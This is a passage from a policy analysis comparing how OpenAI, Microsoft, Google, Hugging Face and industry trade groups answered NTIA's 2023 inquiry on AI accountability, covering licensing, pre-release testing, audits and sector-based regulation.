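Preparing the licensing system early also makes sense. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), whose co-authors included several OpenAI employees writing in a personal capacity, argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and are hard to contain once a model spreads. It said that existing models did not yet seem to have capabilities that severe, but that regulators should assume the next generation could. Congress would need time to create an agency, and companies could meanwhile develop the tests the agency would use.

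The plan's weakness is that its firm duties apply only to future models. Safety testing of ChatGPT, which was already in wide use, would have remained voluntary. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, wanted the law to require AI companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access, as Hendrix recorded in *Transcript* (2023). Marcus proposed a safety review before any widespread release, like those for new drugs. OpenAI had already put GPT-4 through months of internal and external testing, so a basic testing law would probably have required little extra work from it, and would also have bound competitors that tested less.

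Policymakers could prepare for future models without leaving current ones to voluntary commitments. Anderljung and colleagues proposed risk assessments and outside scrutiny for the most advanced models, and said developers could adopt versions of these standards for existing ones. They also thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough for frontier models.

In its comment, OpenAI pointed out that many existing laws already applied to its products and that regulators in medicine, education and employment were adapting their rules to AI. It called this work a critical part of accountability and presented voluntary commitments as an interim step. The point about existing laws answers the charge that current models would be unregulated, since an employer that used ChatGPT to discriminate would still be breaking the law. But those laws did not require developers to test general-purpose models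 before release, so the objection about testing remains.

Liability for harm could have given developers another reason to test. Altman told senators that AI companies, businesses building on their models and users should share responsibility according to the choices each controlled. He warned that lax rules could let a company profit at society's expense, and that overly strict ones could lead companies to heavily restrict what users can do. He did not propose a specific liability rule, so testing was still left to the developer's judgement.

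OpenAI's position later changed. Fortune (2025) described Altman's Senate testimony in May 2025, which emphasised American innovation, as "worlds away" from his call for licensing two years earlier. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework centred on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, noted that CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. This nearly reverses the 2023 proposal, because testing would be compulsory and developers would not need permission.

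## Microsoft's proposal to license models and data centres

Microsoft proposed requiring licences for both the developers of highly capable models and the operators of the data centres that train or run them. OpenAI had mentioned only briefly that licensing could extend to computing providers.

*Governing AI* (Smith 2023), a blueprint by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed Altman's call for licences and for a new agency to issue them. It appeared on 25 May 2023, nine days after Altman's Senate hearing, and describes the licences at length. Microsoft sent NTIA a 16-page comment in June, and on 12 September Smith defended the scheme before a Senate subcommittee in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith 2023).

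The comment made six recommendations, according to Torres, in *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability*, and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*:

1. Build on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.
2. Regulate each layer of AI technology separately, with licences for foundation models and infrastructure providers.
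3. Create a public registry of high-risk systems, and let people know when AI has generated what they are seeing.
4. Give regulators bigger budgets, and teach them and lawmakers about AI.
5. Fund research on evaluations, explainability and how people interact with AI.
6. Develop international standards, following the ISO 27001 series on information security.

Goodman cites page 7 of the comment as the source for the licences, but cites the blueprint as the source for the new agency and Microsoft's proposals on government suppliers.

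### Duties for each layer

Engineers call the layers of technology that make up a software service its "tech stack". Smith's version has five layers, but he proposed duties for three: the applications that people use, the models that applications rely on, and the data centres where developers train and run models. ChatGPT, for instance, is an application, and GPT-4 is a model behind it. OpenAI developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, that Microsoft had built solely for OpenAI with more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors.

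Dividing the duties makes sense because each company sees and controls different things. A data-centre operator knows how much computing power a customer uses, but not whether the customer's loan decisions are fair. Smith wrote that the company putting a model into a product is often the only one that can test how it will affect people.

For applications, Microsoft mainly wanted agencies and courts to enforce existing law. A bank that uses AI, for example, still may not refuse a mortgage because of an applicant's race or gender. Smith asked for more AI experts at regulators, but not for a general duty to test applications before release. He made an exception for AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. The law would require developers to build "safety brakes" that can disengage these systems, and would require operators to test the systems regularly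 and run them only in licensed data centres. Smith wanted it to be "provable" that humans could stay in control at all times.

For highly capable foundation models, Smith thought that existing law and the companies' self-restraint were not enough. Developers would need a licence from the new agency, and he suggested conditions such as:

- notifying the agency before a large training run
- assessing the model for dangerous or "breakthrough" capabilities
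- extensive testing before release by internal and external experts
- controls on deployment that reflect the remaining risk
- monitoring after release

Smith's licence would cover a model's release as well as its creation. OpenAI's comment had not clearly proposed licensing both. That May, Smith said the agency should know about the testing before a developer deployed a model, and that the model should have to meet safety requirements, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* But he did not propose a pass mark or say who would choose the external experts. His wording was more tentative by September, when he told senators that a licence "may require" testing before release.

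Smith's proposed licence appears to cover more models than OpenAI's, which would have exempted GPT-4. He used GPT-4 as an example of a highly capable model, but left governments to set the threshold with help from developers. He suggested basing the threshold on training compute at first and soon moving to a measure of capabilities.

The data-centre licence would help enforce the model licence. Training an advanced model takes huge amounts of computing power and specialised chips, and a large data centre is easier for a regulator to find than a piece of software. Operators would qualify by meeting standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety. They would then have to protect models from attack, share information about threats with developers and the regulator, and be able to intervene if the safety brakes on an infrastructure system failed.

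Smith took the idea of customer checks from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify clients' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. If an unlicensed company tried to rent 10,000 processors for three months, the data-centre operator would check who the company was and whether it had a licence, and might have to report the large order to the regulator. Developers would also have to "know the cloud" by using only licensed data centres. Smith limited the customer checks to "certain instances", such as sensitive uses, and had not decided which company should collect customers' details. He acknowledged that anyone with access to a model's weights could easily move them to another country, so he wanted governments with similar safety goals to cooperate.

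### Who would be responsible for a bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank launches a chatbot that answers mortgage questions and decides which customers to refer to a loan officer. The bank builds it on a licensed model that it accesses through a cloud company's service.

The cloud company holds the data-centre licence. It protects the model's weights and, if the regulator treats lending as a sensitive use, verifies the bank's identity. The model's developer notified the regulator before training, had its own staff and outsiders test the model, and obtained a licence to release it. It also monitors the model after release. The bank needs no AI licence, but it must obey existing lending law, so in practice it has to test whether the chatbot treats similar customers alike. It probably does not need a safety brake, since Smith considered customer-service agents low-risk even within critical infrastructure.

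Suppose that, among customers with the same income and credit history, the chatbot refers 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The bank may well have broken discrimination law, but the developer could still have met every condition of its licence, because it tested the model for dangerous capabilities, not for bias in mortgage referrals. The regulator would look first at the developer's tests and safeguards if a criminal used the same model to write malicious software, and at the cloud company's security if hackers stole the weights from the data centre.

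The bank still depends on the developer for information. An update to the model could suddenly change the chatbot's answers, but none of the licence conditions Smith listed would require the developer to warn the bank or share its test results. Microsoft did promise to help its own customers use AI lawfully, but only voluntarily.

### Testing without a licence

Under Microsoft's proposal, most AI systems would not need a licence, and Microsoft relied on NIST's voluntary framework for these. Its comment recommended building on the framework to speed up the use of impact assessments and red teaming, especially for high-risk systems, according to Search Engine Journal. An impact assessment is a structured review of whom a system could harm and how, which can help red teamers decide what to test.

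In its blueprint, Microsoft promised that experts independent of the product team would red-team its high-risk systems before deployment, though these experts could still be Microsoft employees. In its July commitments, Microsoft (2023) promised that outside experts would test any new highly capable foundation model it trained itself. For OpenAI models, which it was already selling through its cloud service, it promised only to refer customers to any red-teaming results OpenAI made available.

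The blueprint also proposed an executive order under which federal agencies would buy "critical decision systems" only from suppliers that attested they were following NIST's framework. These are AI systems that could significantly affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. A new office at NIST could set the minimum standard. In September, Smith suggested that Congress impose the requirement.

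Self-attestation is a weak check because suppliers vouch for themselves. NIST's framework is also a poor basis for a yes-or-no declaration. A US–EU roadmap that Goodman quotes describes it as "not a compliance mechanism" and not a checklist to use in isolation. Unless the minimum standard were specific, two suppliers could sign the same declaration after doing very different amounts of testing. The advantage of the executive order was that the president could issue it quickly, without waiting for Congress. Microsoft would also have had to change little, because its internal rules already matched the framework closely.

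The public registry would tell people where high-risk systems were in use and what measures were in place to keep them safe and protect people's rights. Smith wanted it written for non-technical readers and pointed to Amsterdam's Algorithm Register, in which the city explains how it uses AI. Unlike Anthropic's secret registry of training runs, Smith's would help people find out about systems already in use, such as an algorithm that screens benefit claims. Smith did not say whether private companies would have to register their systems, whether entries would include test results or who would check the entries.

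Microsoft's measures therefore ranged from binding law to guidance:

| Measure | Who would owe the duty | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law, such as bans on discrimination | Companies that provide or use AI applications | Already mandatory |
| Model licence | Developers of highly capable models | Mandatory under a new law |
| Data-centre licence | Operators of data centres for those models | Mandatory under a new law |
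| Customer checks | Often the data-centre operator | Mandatory for some sensitive uses |
| Safety brakes | Developers and operators of AI that controls critical infrastructure | Mandatory under a new law |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Companies that deploy AI | Mandatory in important cases |
| Self-attestation | Suppliers of critical decision systems to federal agencies | Mandatory for those suppliers only |
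| Public registry | Not specified | Not specified |
| Impact assessments and red teaming under NIST's framework | Companies that build or use AI | Voluntary |

Microsoft's plan left a gap for the kind of system that had prompted much of NTIA's inquiry. A company that built a hiring tool on an ordinary model and sold it to private employers would have to obey discrimination law, but the plan would not require the company to test the tool before selling it.

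### What Microsoft stood to gain or lose

Microsoft had a business in all three layers. It sold applications such as the code-writing tool GitHub Copilot, offered OpenAI's models to other companies and ran data centres. Most of the new duties it proposed would apply to models and data centres, where the cost of computing already kept most companies out. A start-up that could not afford its own licensed data centre would have to rent from a company that had one, such as Microsoft. GeekWire pointed out that licensing could protect established companies from competition, and that Microsoft already had nearly 350 employees specialising in AI governance.

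Smith's blueprint partly addresses this concern. He wanted developers to have a choice of several licensed cloud companies, and he would also let them build and license their own data centres, though few start-ups could afford to.

Relying on existing law for applications also suited Microsoft, because most of its office and search products would need no new approval and business customers would be responsible for how they used its AI services.

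But licensing could also have hurt the company. A regulator could have delayed an OpenAI model that Microsoft's own products needed, and Microsoft would have had to qualify for licences and meet continuing requirements at its data centres. It might also have had to report OpenAI's large training runs to the regulator, despite its investment in OpenAI. Smith did not say what would happen to an operator that failed to report a customer, or whether someone else should check customers in which the operator had a stake.

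## Google's proposal to work through existing regulators

Google wanted the agencies that already oversaw medicine, finance and other fields to regulate the use of AI in those fields, with technical help from NIST. It opposed creating a single AI regulator, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI's chief executive had called for a new agency to license advanced models. *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'*, a note on the website of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed Google's opposition.

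Google filed its 33-page comment jointly with Google DeepMind, its AI research laboratory. Goodman cites the comment by page in NTIA's 2024 report, and Torres and Search Engine Journal summarise Google's main recommendations.

Google's comment covered a wider range of technology than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Google warned policymakers not to treat all AI as generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. According to Torres, the company asked that new rules not hinder Search, Gmail, Maps and Translate, which all use AI. A requirement to test for weapon-making instructions makes sense for a chatbot but would be pointless for software that estimates driving times. The warning was sensible, and it also protected Google's best-known products. But rules designed for driving-time estimates or loan decisions can fail to cover dangers that only a general-purpose model poses.

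### How the hub and spokes would work

Google called its proposal a "hub-and-spoke" model. NIST, the hub, would give other agencies technical guidance on managing AI risks, and sector regulators, the spokes, would oversee how companies in their fields used AI. OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* (2023), citing the *Washington Post*, quotes Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, as saying that regulators had to understand the "unique nuances" of each sector. Walker also said that the government would need experts who knew how the models worked.

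NIST already had experience with the technical side of this job. Since 2002 it has tested the accuracy of private companies' facial recognition software, and Goodman notes that it found differences in accuracy by race and gender. But NIST's guidance would become binding only if a regulator with legal powers adopted it.

Suppose a company builds an AI tool that looks for lung cancer in chest X-rays. In its guidance, NIST might advise the company to measure how many cancers the tool misses, with separate figures for different groups of patients and different X-ray machines, but it would probably not say how many misses are too many. Technical standards often explain how to measure a risk without setting a limit, as Goodman points out, and it takes a law or regulation to set one.

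Under Google's proposal, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before they go on sale, would decide whether an AI tool that looks for cancer in scans is accurate enough. Suppose the tool misses 4% of cancers on new machines and 15% on old ones. The FDA would want to know whether a radiologist also reads every scan, how many cancers radiologists miss on their own, and how much harm a late diagnosis does. It might approve the tool for new machines only and require the company to track errors after the sale. A banking regulator could use the same guidance on measuring errors from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to examine a loan tool, but it would apply lending law and set a different limit on errors.

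A small version of this arrangement was already under way when NTIA reported. Goodman says the Labor Department's Office of Disability Employment Policy was adapting NIST's risk framework for employers that use AI in recruitment, so that they do not shut out disabled applicants. The office did not need a new agency or law to do this. But a hub-and-spoke system is only as strict as its individual regulators, and this office was writing guidance, which employers could ignore as long as they obeyed existing disability law.

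*Recommendations for Regulating AI*, an undated Google position paper, similarly proposed extending existing regulatory reviews to AI applications if the government decided it needed to act at all. Where existing rules did not clearly cover an application, the government would publish "due diligence" criteria, and companies would first assess and document the risks themselves, possibly with further scrutiny after launch. In its 2025 comments on the federal AI Action Plan, Google still wanted a risk-based approach to AI applications, built on existing regulations.

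### What Google would require

Google's proposals were firmest where law already existed:

| Measure | Who would act | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Existing sector law, such as the review of medical devices | Companies that sell or use AI in that sector | Already mandatory |
| NIST's technical guidance | Sector regulators and the companies they oversee | Voluntary unless a regulator adopts it |
| Documentation of high-risk systems | Deployers | Endorsed, but legal force unclear |
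| Independent risk assessments of high-risk systems | Deployers | Endorsed, but legal force unclear |
| Model and data cards | Developers | Recommended |
| Red teaming and pre-release tests of general-purpose models | Developers | No known proposal |

The two entries marked "unclear" are the most important, and press accounts of them differ. Torres writes that deployers of high-risk systems would document them and "undergo independent risk assessments", and mentions this alongside a request for legislation that supports innovation. Search Engine Journal says Google supported "encouraging" proportional measures for high-risk AI. Neither quotes Google's sentence. "Undergo" could describe a legal duty or good practice, while "encouraging" suggests something weaker than a duty.

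NTIA's report does not settle whether Google wanted the law to require independent assessments of high-risk systems. Goodman gives examples of commenters who wanted compulsory accountability measures, including Anthropic, and of others who thought voluntary commitments would be enough, including OpenAI, but does not list Google in either group. The safest reading is that Google endorsed the assessments without clearly asking for a law to require them, so its comment should not be counted as support for a mandatory duty.

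Google supported risk assessments by both AI developers and deployers, but in Torres's summary only deployers of high-risk systems would have independent assessments. If a hospital builds a diagnostic assistant on a rented general-purpose model, an assessor can test the assistant but may learn little about how the developer trained the model. The assessment would then depend heavily on what the developer chose to disclose.

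Google recommended documenting AI systems with model cards, which describe a model's intended uses, performance and limits, and data cards, which do the same for training data. Goodman cites Google's view that developers, users and regulators could all find these useful, and that expert reviewers should get more technical detail "where appropriate". Google also wanted disclosures to explain the "general logic and assumptions" behind an application. It considered it good practice to name the inputs that most affect the results, and any expected inputs that the developer had left out, such as race or gender.

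For the X-ray tool, the company might disclose that the image and the patient's age matter most and that the tool does not use race. A doctor could then see that the tool ignores the patient's smoking history and allow for that. The statement about race would not rule out unequal performance, because the tool might still work less well for other patients if most of the training images came from white patients.

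A developer that decided what to include in its model cards could omit a lot, as Google's own cards showed. The card for PaLM 2, the language model behind Google's Bard chatbot, covered intended uses and known limitations but gave little detail about the training data. Goodman adds that Google had still not published a card for Bard itself when NTIA's report came out in March 2024.

Google also wanted flexibility in the terms regulators used. It accepted that shared definitions would help, but said their application would vary by country, sector and use, and that the definitions should be able to change with the technology. This flexibility suits a system of many regulators, but would make their results harder to compare.

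### Red teaming and tests before release

Google does not appear to have proposed any legal duty to red-team general-purpose models or test them before release. Search Engine Journal mentions red teaming in its summaries of the OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic comments, but for Google it lists only internal risk assessments and fairness evaluations. Goodman's discussion of compulsory red teaming cites Anthropic but not Google. These accounts are evidence of Google's priorities, but they may have left out a suggestion made somewhere in its 33-page comment.

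In May 2023, less than three weeks before the deadline for comments, a paper led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind suggested that regulation could set a minimum period for evaluating frontier models before deployment. The suggestion, which Goodman quotes, included a minimum period of access for outside researchers and auditors. The paper did not commit Google to this position, but it shows that researchers at Google DeepMind had considered compulsory tests by the time Google wrote to NTIA.

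### Trade-offs and legal barriers

Google told NTIA that some goals of AI accountability conflict. Goodman cites three examples from the comment:

- **Transparency and security.** If a bank publishes how its fraud detector works, customers can check it, but criminals can learn to avoid it.
- **Transparency and accuracy.** A doctor can follow a five-question checklist more easily than a neural network, but the network may find more cancers.
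- **Data minimisation and accuracy.** Data minimisation means collecting no more personal data than a task needs. A diagnostic tool trained without patients' medical histories protects their privacy better, but it may make more mistakes.

Good design can reduce these conflicts. A bank can show its fraud detector to a regulator without publishing the details, and Google similarly suggests giving extra technical information to expert reviewers. Goodman also mentions limited API access for researchers and technologies that protect personal data during an evaluation. Transparency can even improve accuracy, because reviewers who understand how a tool reaches its answers are more likely to spot its errors.

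Commenters disagreed about who should settle such conflicts. Mastercard told NTIA that organisations were best placed to weigh them for themselves, while others wanted more guidance from government. Under Google's model, a sector regulator could decide. The FDA, for example, might accept a tool that is hard to explain if it finds many more cancers. Google had a commercial interest in how these conflicts were settled, particularly on data minimisation, because its advertising business relies on personal data. But it joined the many commenters who, according to Goodman, considered a federal privacy law necessary or important for trustworthy AI.

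Google also asked policymakers to remove legal barriers to accountability work. Torres does not say which barriers Google meant. Anthropic had raised antitrust law as a barrier, and Goodman writes that outside researchers risk being sued for breach of copyright or contract if, for example, they collect data from a service against its terms. Privacy rules can also be a barrier. A company that is not allowed to record patients' ethnicity cannot easily check whether a tool works equally well for different ethnic groups.

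Removing these barriers would help people who want to test AI systems, but it would not make a reluctant company test its own. Some of the barriers come from the companies themselves. Google could change its terms of use to protect researchers who study its services, without any action from Congress.

### The case for regulating uses

Google's best argument is that the harm an AI system does depends on how people use it. A model that gets 2% of quantities wrong would spoil an occasional meal if it were used in a recipe app, but it could kill patients if a hospital used it to recommend drug doses. Testing the model alone would show the same error rate in both cases, and only someone who knew the use could judge whether that rate was acceptable. NTIA accepted part of this argument, since Goodman writes that it is difficult to decide what counts as high risk without knowing the specific use.

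Sector regulators already know how AI is used in their industries. They also have legal powers and experience with the companies they oversee, so the government could start work without waiting for Congress to create an agency. Google's Kent Walker thought licences for large models were worth exploring, but according to OnMSFT he wanted a broader approach that covered every sector.

A regulator that knows its field can also compare an AI system with the realistic alternative. Google wanted policymakers to recognise that even imperfect AI can improve services, cut costs and make help more widely available. If the X-ray tool misses 8% of cancers and radiologists working alone miss 12%, banning it for being imperfect would lead to more deaths. The comparison should also account for how errors spread, because a flawed tool repeats the same mistake in every hospital that buys it, while radiologists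 make different mistakes.

The main objection to Google's proposal is that no sector regulator oversees a general-purpose model before it has a specific use. When a developer finishes training one, the FDA has no medical device to review and a banking regulator has no loan decisions to check. A novice who used the model to write malicious software would not be a deployer in any regulated sector, and NIST, as the hub, could only publish advice. The Future Society, a nonprofit, warned NTIA of a "regulatory vacuum" in which developers of general-purpose systems would compete by lowering their standards. Goodman also notes that foundation models carry risks that cut across sectors, and that not every sector regulator has enough expertise in AI.

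The gap is wider for models whose weights are public. In March 2024, Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), a later submission to NTIA on such models, described the company as one of only a handful to have released both state-of-the-art closed models and open-weight models. Anyone can download and run an open model, so its developer may not know who is deploying it, let alone which agency oversees them.

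Even when every use of AI has a regulator, the regulators may duplicate one another's work. If a model often produces made-up facts, the agencies responsible for hospitals, banks and schools could each discover the fault separately. Each could restrict products in its own field, but only the developer could correct the model, and under Google's plan none of them would clearly have the power to require the developer to correct it.

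NIST has since begun to fill part of this gap by testing models itself. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would submit their frontier systems to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*, the centre would check them before public release for vulnerability to cyberattack, risk of military misuse and other threats to national security. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) adds that the agreements also allow assessments after deployment. NIST, the proposed hub, can therefore examine Google's most capable models before any sector regulator has a product to review, though it does so by agreement with the company.

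## What other developers and their trade groups proposed

*Where are the good policy ideas?*, Imbue's analysis of all the comments to NTIA, counts 52 companies and 31 industry groups. Besides Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, the companies included IBM and smaller developers such as Hugging Face, Stability AI and Imbue itself. Large companies also commented through trade associations, which asked for less regulation than Anthropic or Microsoft did.

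### Hugging Face: documentation that outsiders can check

Hugging Face, a French-American company, runs the most widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. It told NTIA that AI testing had not kept up with the move from research to products. Researchers had designed the standard benchmarks to compare scientific ideas in the open, but a good score does not show that a model suits a particular job. Companies were also increasingly evaluating their models in private, so outsiders could not check for data contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data and inflate its score.

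The company's first proposal was to document models and datasets with model and dataset cards, which Google also recommended. A firm considering a model for screening job applications could use the cards to see whether anyone had tested it for that purpose.

Hugging Face considered documentation necessary but not sufficient. A small team of mostly technical staff can find only some of a system's biases, particularly if its main job is to improve performance. Outsiders had shown how biases in commercial face recognition, image generators and chatbots could affect users. Hugging Face therefore wanted external audits to verify developers' documentation and to investigate systems that people suspected of harming them. If a group of rejected tenants, for example, could prompt an audit, the developer would no longer control which questions the auditor asked.

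It wanted academics, advocacy groups and journalists to take part as well as professional auditors. It said that companies should try to make their systems safe, but that expecting them to foresee every social effect and settle conflicts between values was unrealistic and "contrary to democratic values".

Hugging Face wanted assessments at three points: when a developer first releases a model or dataset, when someone builds it into a larger system, and when that system goes into use. For example, a developer might check whether a language dataset associates marginalised groups with negative language when first using it to train a content moderation system. In *AI Policy @🤗*, its summary of the comment, Hugging Face warned that assessing only the final stage could encourage superficial compliance and leave deeper problems unaddressed until they had done significant harm.

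Its proposals varied in firmness:

| Measure | Who would act | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and identify the system | Companies that deploy AI | Mandatory |
| Let people inspect specific decisions about them | Not specified | Mandatory under new legal rules |
| Mark changes to the underlying model | Companies that deploy models | Suggested as a requirement |
| Give external auditors technical details | Audited companies | Firm, with no exception for trade secrets |
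| Evaluate performance and risks before commercial deployment | Not specified | Firm, but legal force unclear |
| Meet minimum standards for model and dataset cards | Developers | Recommended, but legal force unclear |
| Obtain formal certification | Developers above a threshold | Conditional on a threshold that Hugging Face did not set |
| Publish test data | Companies that deploy systems | Voluntary, with incentives |

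Hugging Face's rule on evaluation comes closest to Anthropic's call for testing before release. The company said that nobody should commercially deploy a model that had not been evaluated for both performance and risk. But it did not set a pass mark or require outside testing, so a developer could apparently comply by testing its own model and releasing it whatever the result. Hugging Face's comment does not mention red teaming.

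Marking model changes would help investigators work out why a chatbot's answers differ. Suppose a chatbot gives a customer discriminatory advice on Monday and sensible advice on Friday. The developer may have corrected that one answer without fixing the cause, or the model may have produced a different answer by chance. A version label would show whether the model had changed. Access to the old version, which Hugging Face considered ideal, would let an investigator repeat the test.

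Hugging Face said that trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements could not override the need to give external auditors technical details. Anthropic suggested that auditors sign non-disclosure agreements and publish only their main findings, which could satisfy that condition because the auditors would still see the details. The two companies differed more on what the public should see. Hugging Face wanted a central repository of audits, as open as possible, partly so that ten companies building on the same model would not each have to evaluate it from scratch. Goodman writes that any public registry would have to balance transparency against the danger of exposing weaknesses to attackers.

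Hugging Face had a commercial interest in openness. Its platform already hosted model and dataset cards, so disclosure rules would have required more change from companies with closed models. Hugging Face pointed out that large companies can afford the legal work for formal certification much more easily than universities, nonprofits and small firms, and warned against rules that would entrench a few companies' control over AI.

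### Duties scaled to risk

Most companies that discussed the matter wanted stricter duties for riskier systems. Imbue found that 20 companies used the phrase "risk-based" and that it was the only one of them to oppose the approach. The phrase doesn't specify the duties, so a high-risk system might need a compulsory outside audit or just a more thorough review by its maker. Imbue objected that risk-based regulation favours companies because it relies on their own assessments instead of making them liable for harm.

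IBM was among the companies that referred NTIA to NIST, and Imbue says that every comment mentioning NIST's framework or a similar standard was positive about it. In separate comments to NIST, IBM had argued that many of the most significant risks depend on how people use a system, and that some appear so far downstream that a developer can do little about them early on. Like Google's argument for sector regulators, this points towards duties on particular uses and leaves the same gap for general-purpose models.

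According to Goodman, Salesforce wanted rules largely consistent across sectors, with different treatment for some uses. In a passage that Imbue quotes, Adobe recommended a flexible approach in which the government would develop standards and encourage companies to adopt accountability measures.

Companies also disagreed about which businesses in the AI supply chain should be responsible. Databricks, a data and AI company, told NTIA that any obligation to inform people about an AI tool should fall on the deployer, because the deployer exposes them to it. Hugging Face wanted to spread responsibility along the whole chain.

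### What the trade groups asked for

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2023), which represented more than 450 companies, cited Google, Meta, RELX and Adobe as examples of members that had led on AI accountability. It said that for most AI systems, self-assessment and greater transparency would be enough, and legislation or regulation "would do more harm than good". It opposed "one-size-fits-all" mandates, including external audits and government approval before sale.

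SIIA accepted firmer rules for high-risk systems. It wanted the agency responsible for each sector to choose the right measures, which could include audits. It also saw possible value in a federal law that would define high-risk systems, assign them to agencies and override state AI laws. SIIA described the FDA's pre-sale review of AI medical devices as perhaps the most robust example of government oversight so far. It therefore opposed a general requirement for approval before sale, but left room for such a requirement in particular fields.

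Google and SIIA made similar proposals. Both relied on sector regulators and NIST's technical guidance, and SIIA recommended starting from Google's definition of a high-risk system, which is one whose intended use poses a material risk of significantly harming people or property, or of endangering access to essential services. They differed somewhat on outside checks. Google endorsed independent assessments of high-risk systems without clearly asking for a law to require them. SIIA left each agency to decide whether to require them, so its approach could produce a binding audit duty in one sector and none in another. SIIA's comment is also a rough guide to Meta's views, but only a rough one because an association needs wording that hundreds of members can accept.

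The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) was more hostile to compulsory audits. It had "strong apprehensions" about requiring any third-party audit, because the field still needed more research, common standards and qualified practitioners. Anthropic had also pointed to a shortage of outside testers, but it wanted the government to help fill the gap and then make testing compulsory. The Chamber did not propose making audits compulsory later. For higher-risk uses, it suggested that a developer might issue a certification explaining the standards it held itself to. No authorised body would back that certification.

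The Chamber was firmer about developers' duties to their customers. It said the law should require developers to give deployers instructions detailed enough to use a system properly, test it for bias, reduce foreseeable risks and keep people in control. Such a requirement would have helped the bank in the earlier chatbot example. The Chamber also praised financial regulation, in which officials examine institutions and correct risks before consumers are harmed. These examinations are compulsory outside checks, although government examiners, not private auditors, conduct them.

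Business Roundtable (2023), an association of more than 200 chief executives, said its members included some of the world's largest AI developers. It wanted policymakers to look for gaps in existing law before writing new rules, and to focus on applications of AI instead of setting standards for the technology. Each organisation would choose safeguards to suit its own industry and uses. In the full letter, as Goodman quotes it, the association asked policymakers to support companies' good-faith efforts and "encourage self-assessments by internal teams". This approach is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's and Microsoft's proposals to place legal duties on developers based on what their models could do.

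Goodman lists BSA (2023), a software industry association, among the supporters of both risk-based accountability and a federal privacy law.

### The case for voluntary measures

A company that tests its own system may produce evidence against itself. Suppose an employer discovers that its hiring tool selects women at 70% of the rate for men. If the employer can be penalised for that finding, but a competitor that never tested cannot, both have a reason not to test. According to Imbue, Johnson & Johnson told NTIA that it preferred a "find-and-fix" approach to "find-and-fine", except in cases of significant wrongdoing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted any law on algorithmic bias to give companies a legal defence if they had tested their own systems and taken active steps to fix the problem.

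This is a good reason to protect companies that test honestly, but not to make testing optional. If every employer had to test its hiring tool, none could gain an advantage by staying ignorant. The same law could require testing and provide a defence for companies that correct the problems they find.

ADP, a payroll company, told NTIA that self-regulation or "soft law" was best in the near term because methods were still improving and formal requirements might soon be out of date. Like OpenAI, ADP and SIIA also said that existing laws applied to AI. The Chamber said that fear of lawsuits and damaged reputations already gave companies strong incentives to avoid harm.

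Audits are also expensive. The Chamber put the cost at up to hundreds of thousands of dollars, without giving a source, and said developers would pass it on to customers. Small firms that could not pay might merge with larger ones or stay out of the market, leaving customers with less choice. This is a strong argument against auditing every AI product, including the spam filters and film recommendations that SIIA gave as examples of low-risk uses. But it is much weaker against auditing the most advanced models, because an audit would add little to the cost of developing one.

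### The answer from civil society

Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, published a framework in August 2023, after the comment period had closed. Goodman quotes them as writing that it "should be clear by now" that self-regulation would fail to prevent harm from AI. They were also sceptical of laws that rely mainly on audits, especially audits by the company itself or a contractor it hires. Like the Chamber, they thought such audits would overburden small businesses, but they concluded that regulators needed stronger rules to enforce.

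Other groups wanted compulsory audits, including the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions. According to Imbue, scholars at the Cordell Institute at Washington University in St. Louis told NTIA that audits and certifications might help but would not create reliable trust without enforceable consumer and civil rights.

The record of voluntary documentation partly supports the critics. Goodman notes that Meta's card for its LLaMA model listed the share of training data from each source, including 67% from one collection of web pages and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. The card for LLaMA 2 described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware or training methods. The BigScience research project showed that fuller disclosure was feasible by publishing a detailed account of the training data for its BLOOMZ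 model. These cases show that developers can disclose less when disclosure is voluntary, but not that a legal requirement would make the models safer.

Imbue suggested that self-regulation is likely to work where a company's commercial incentives match the public's interest. They match fairly well for a spam filter, because users notice when it fails and can switch, but less well for a hiring tool, because the employer is the customer and rejected applicants may never learn that the tool was biased. In its comment to NTIA, Imbue argued that governments should not defer to the industry when writing rules meant to restrain it.

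The accounting firm PwC proposed something between voluntary and compulsory audits. Goodman reports that a company would have to disclose any third-party assurance it had obtained or explain that nobody had done any accountability work. PwC sells assurance services, so it had an interest in the idea. But the proposal would have met the Chamber's objection to compulsory audits, since a company could still skip the audit, while making it harder to hide this from customers.

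## Whether the tests were good enough to require, and who could run them

A law that requires testing achieves little if the tests are poor or if only the developer knows how to run them. Several commenters in 2023 thought both problems were real. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce saw them as a reason not to require outside audits. Anthropic saw them as a reason to build up outside testing first, and OpenAI left the matter open.

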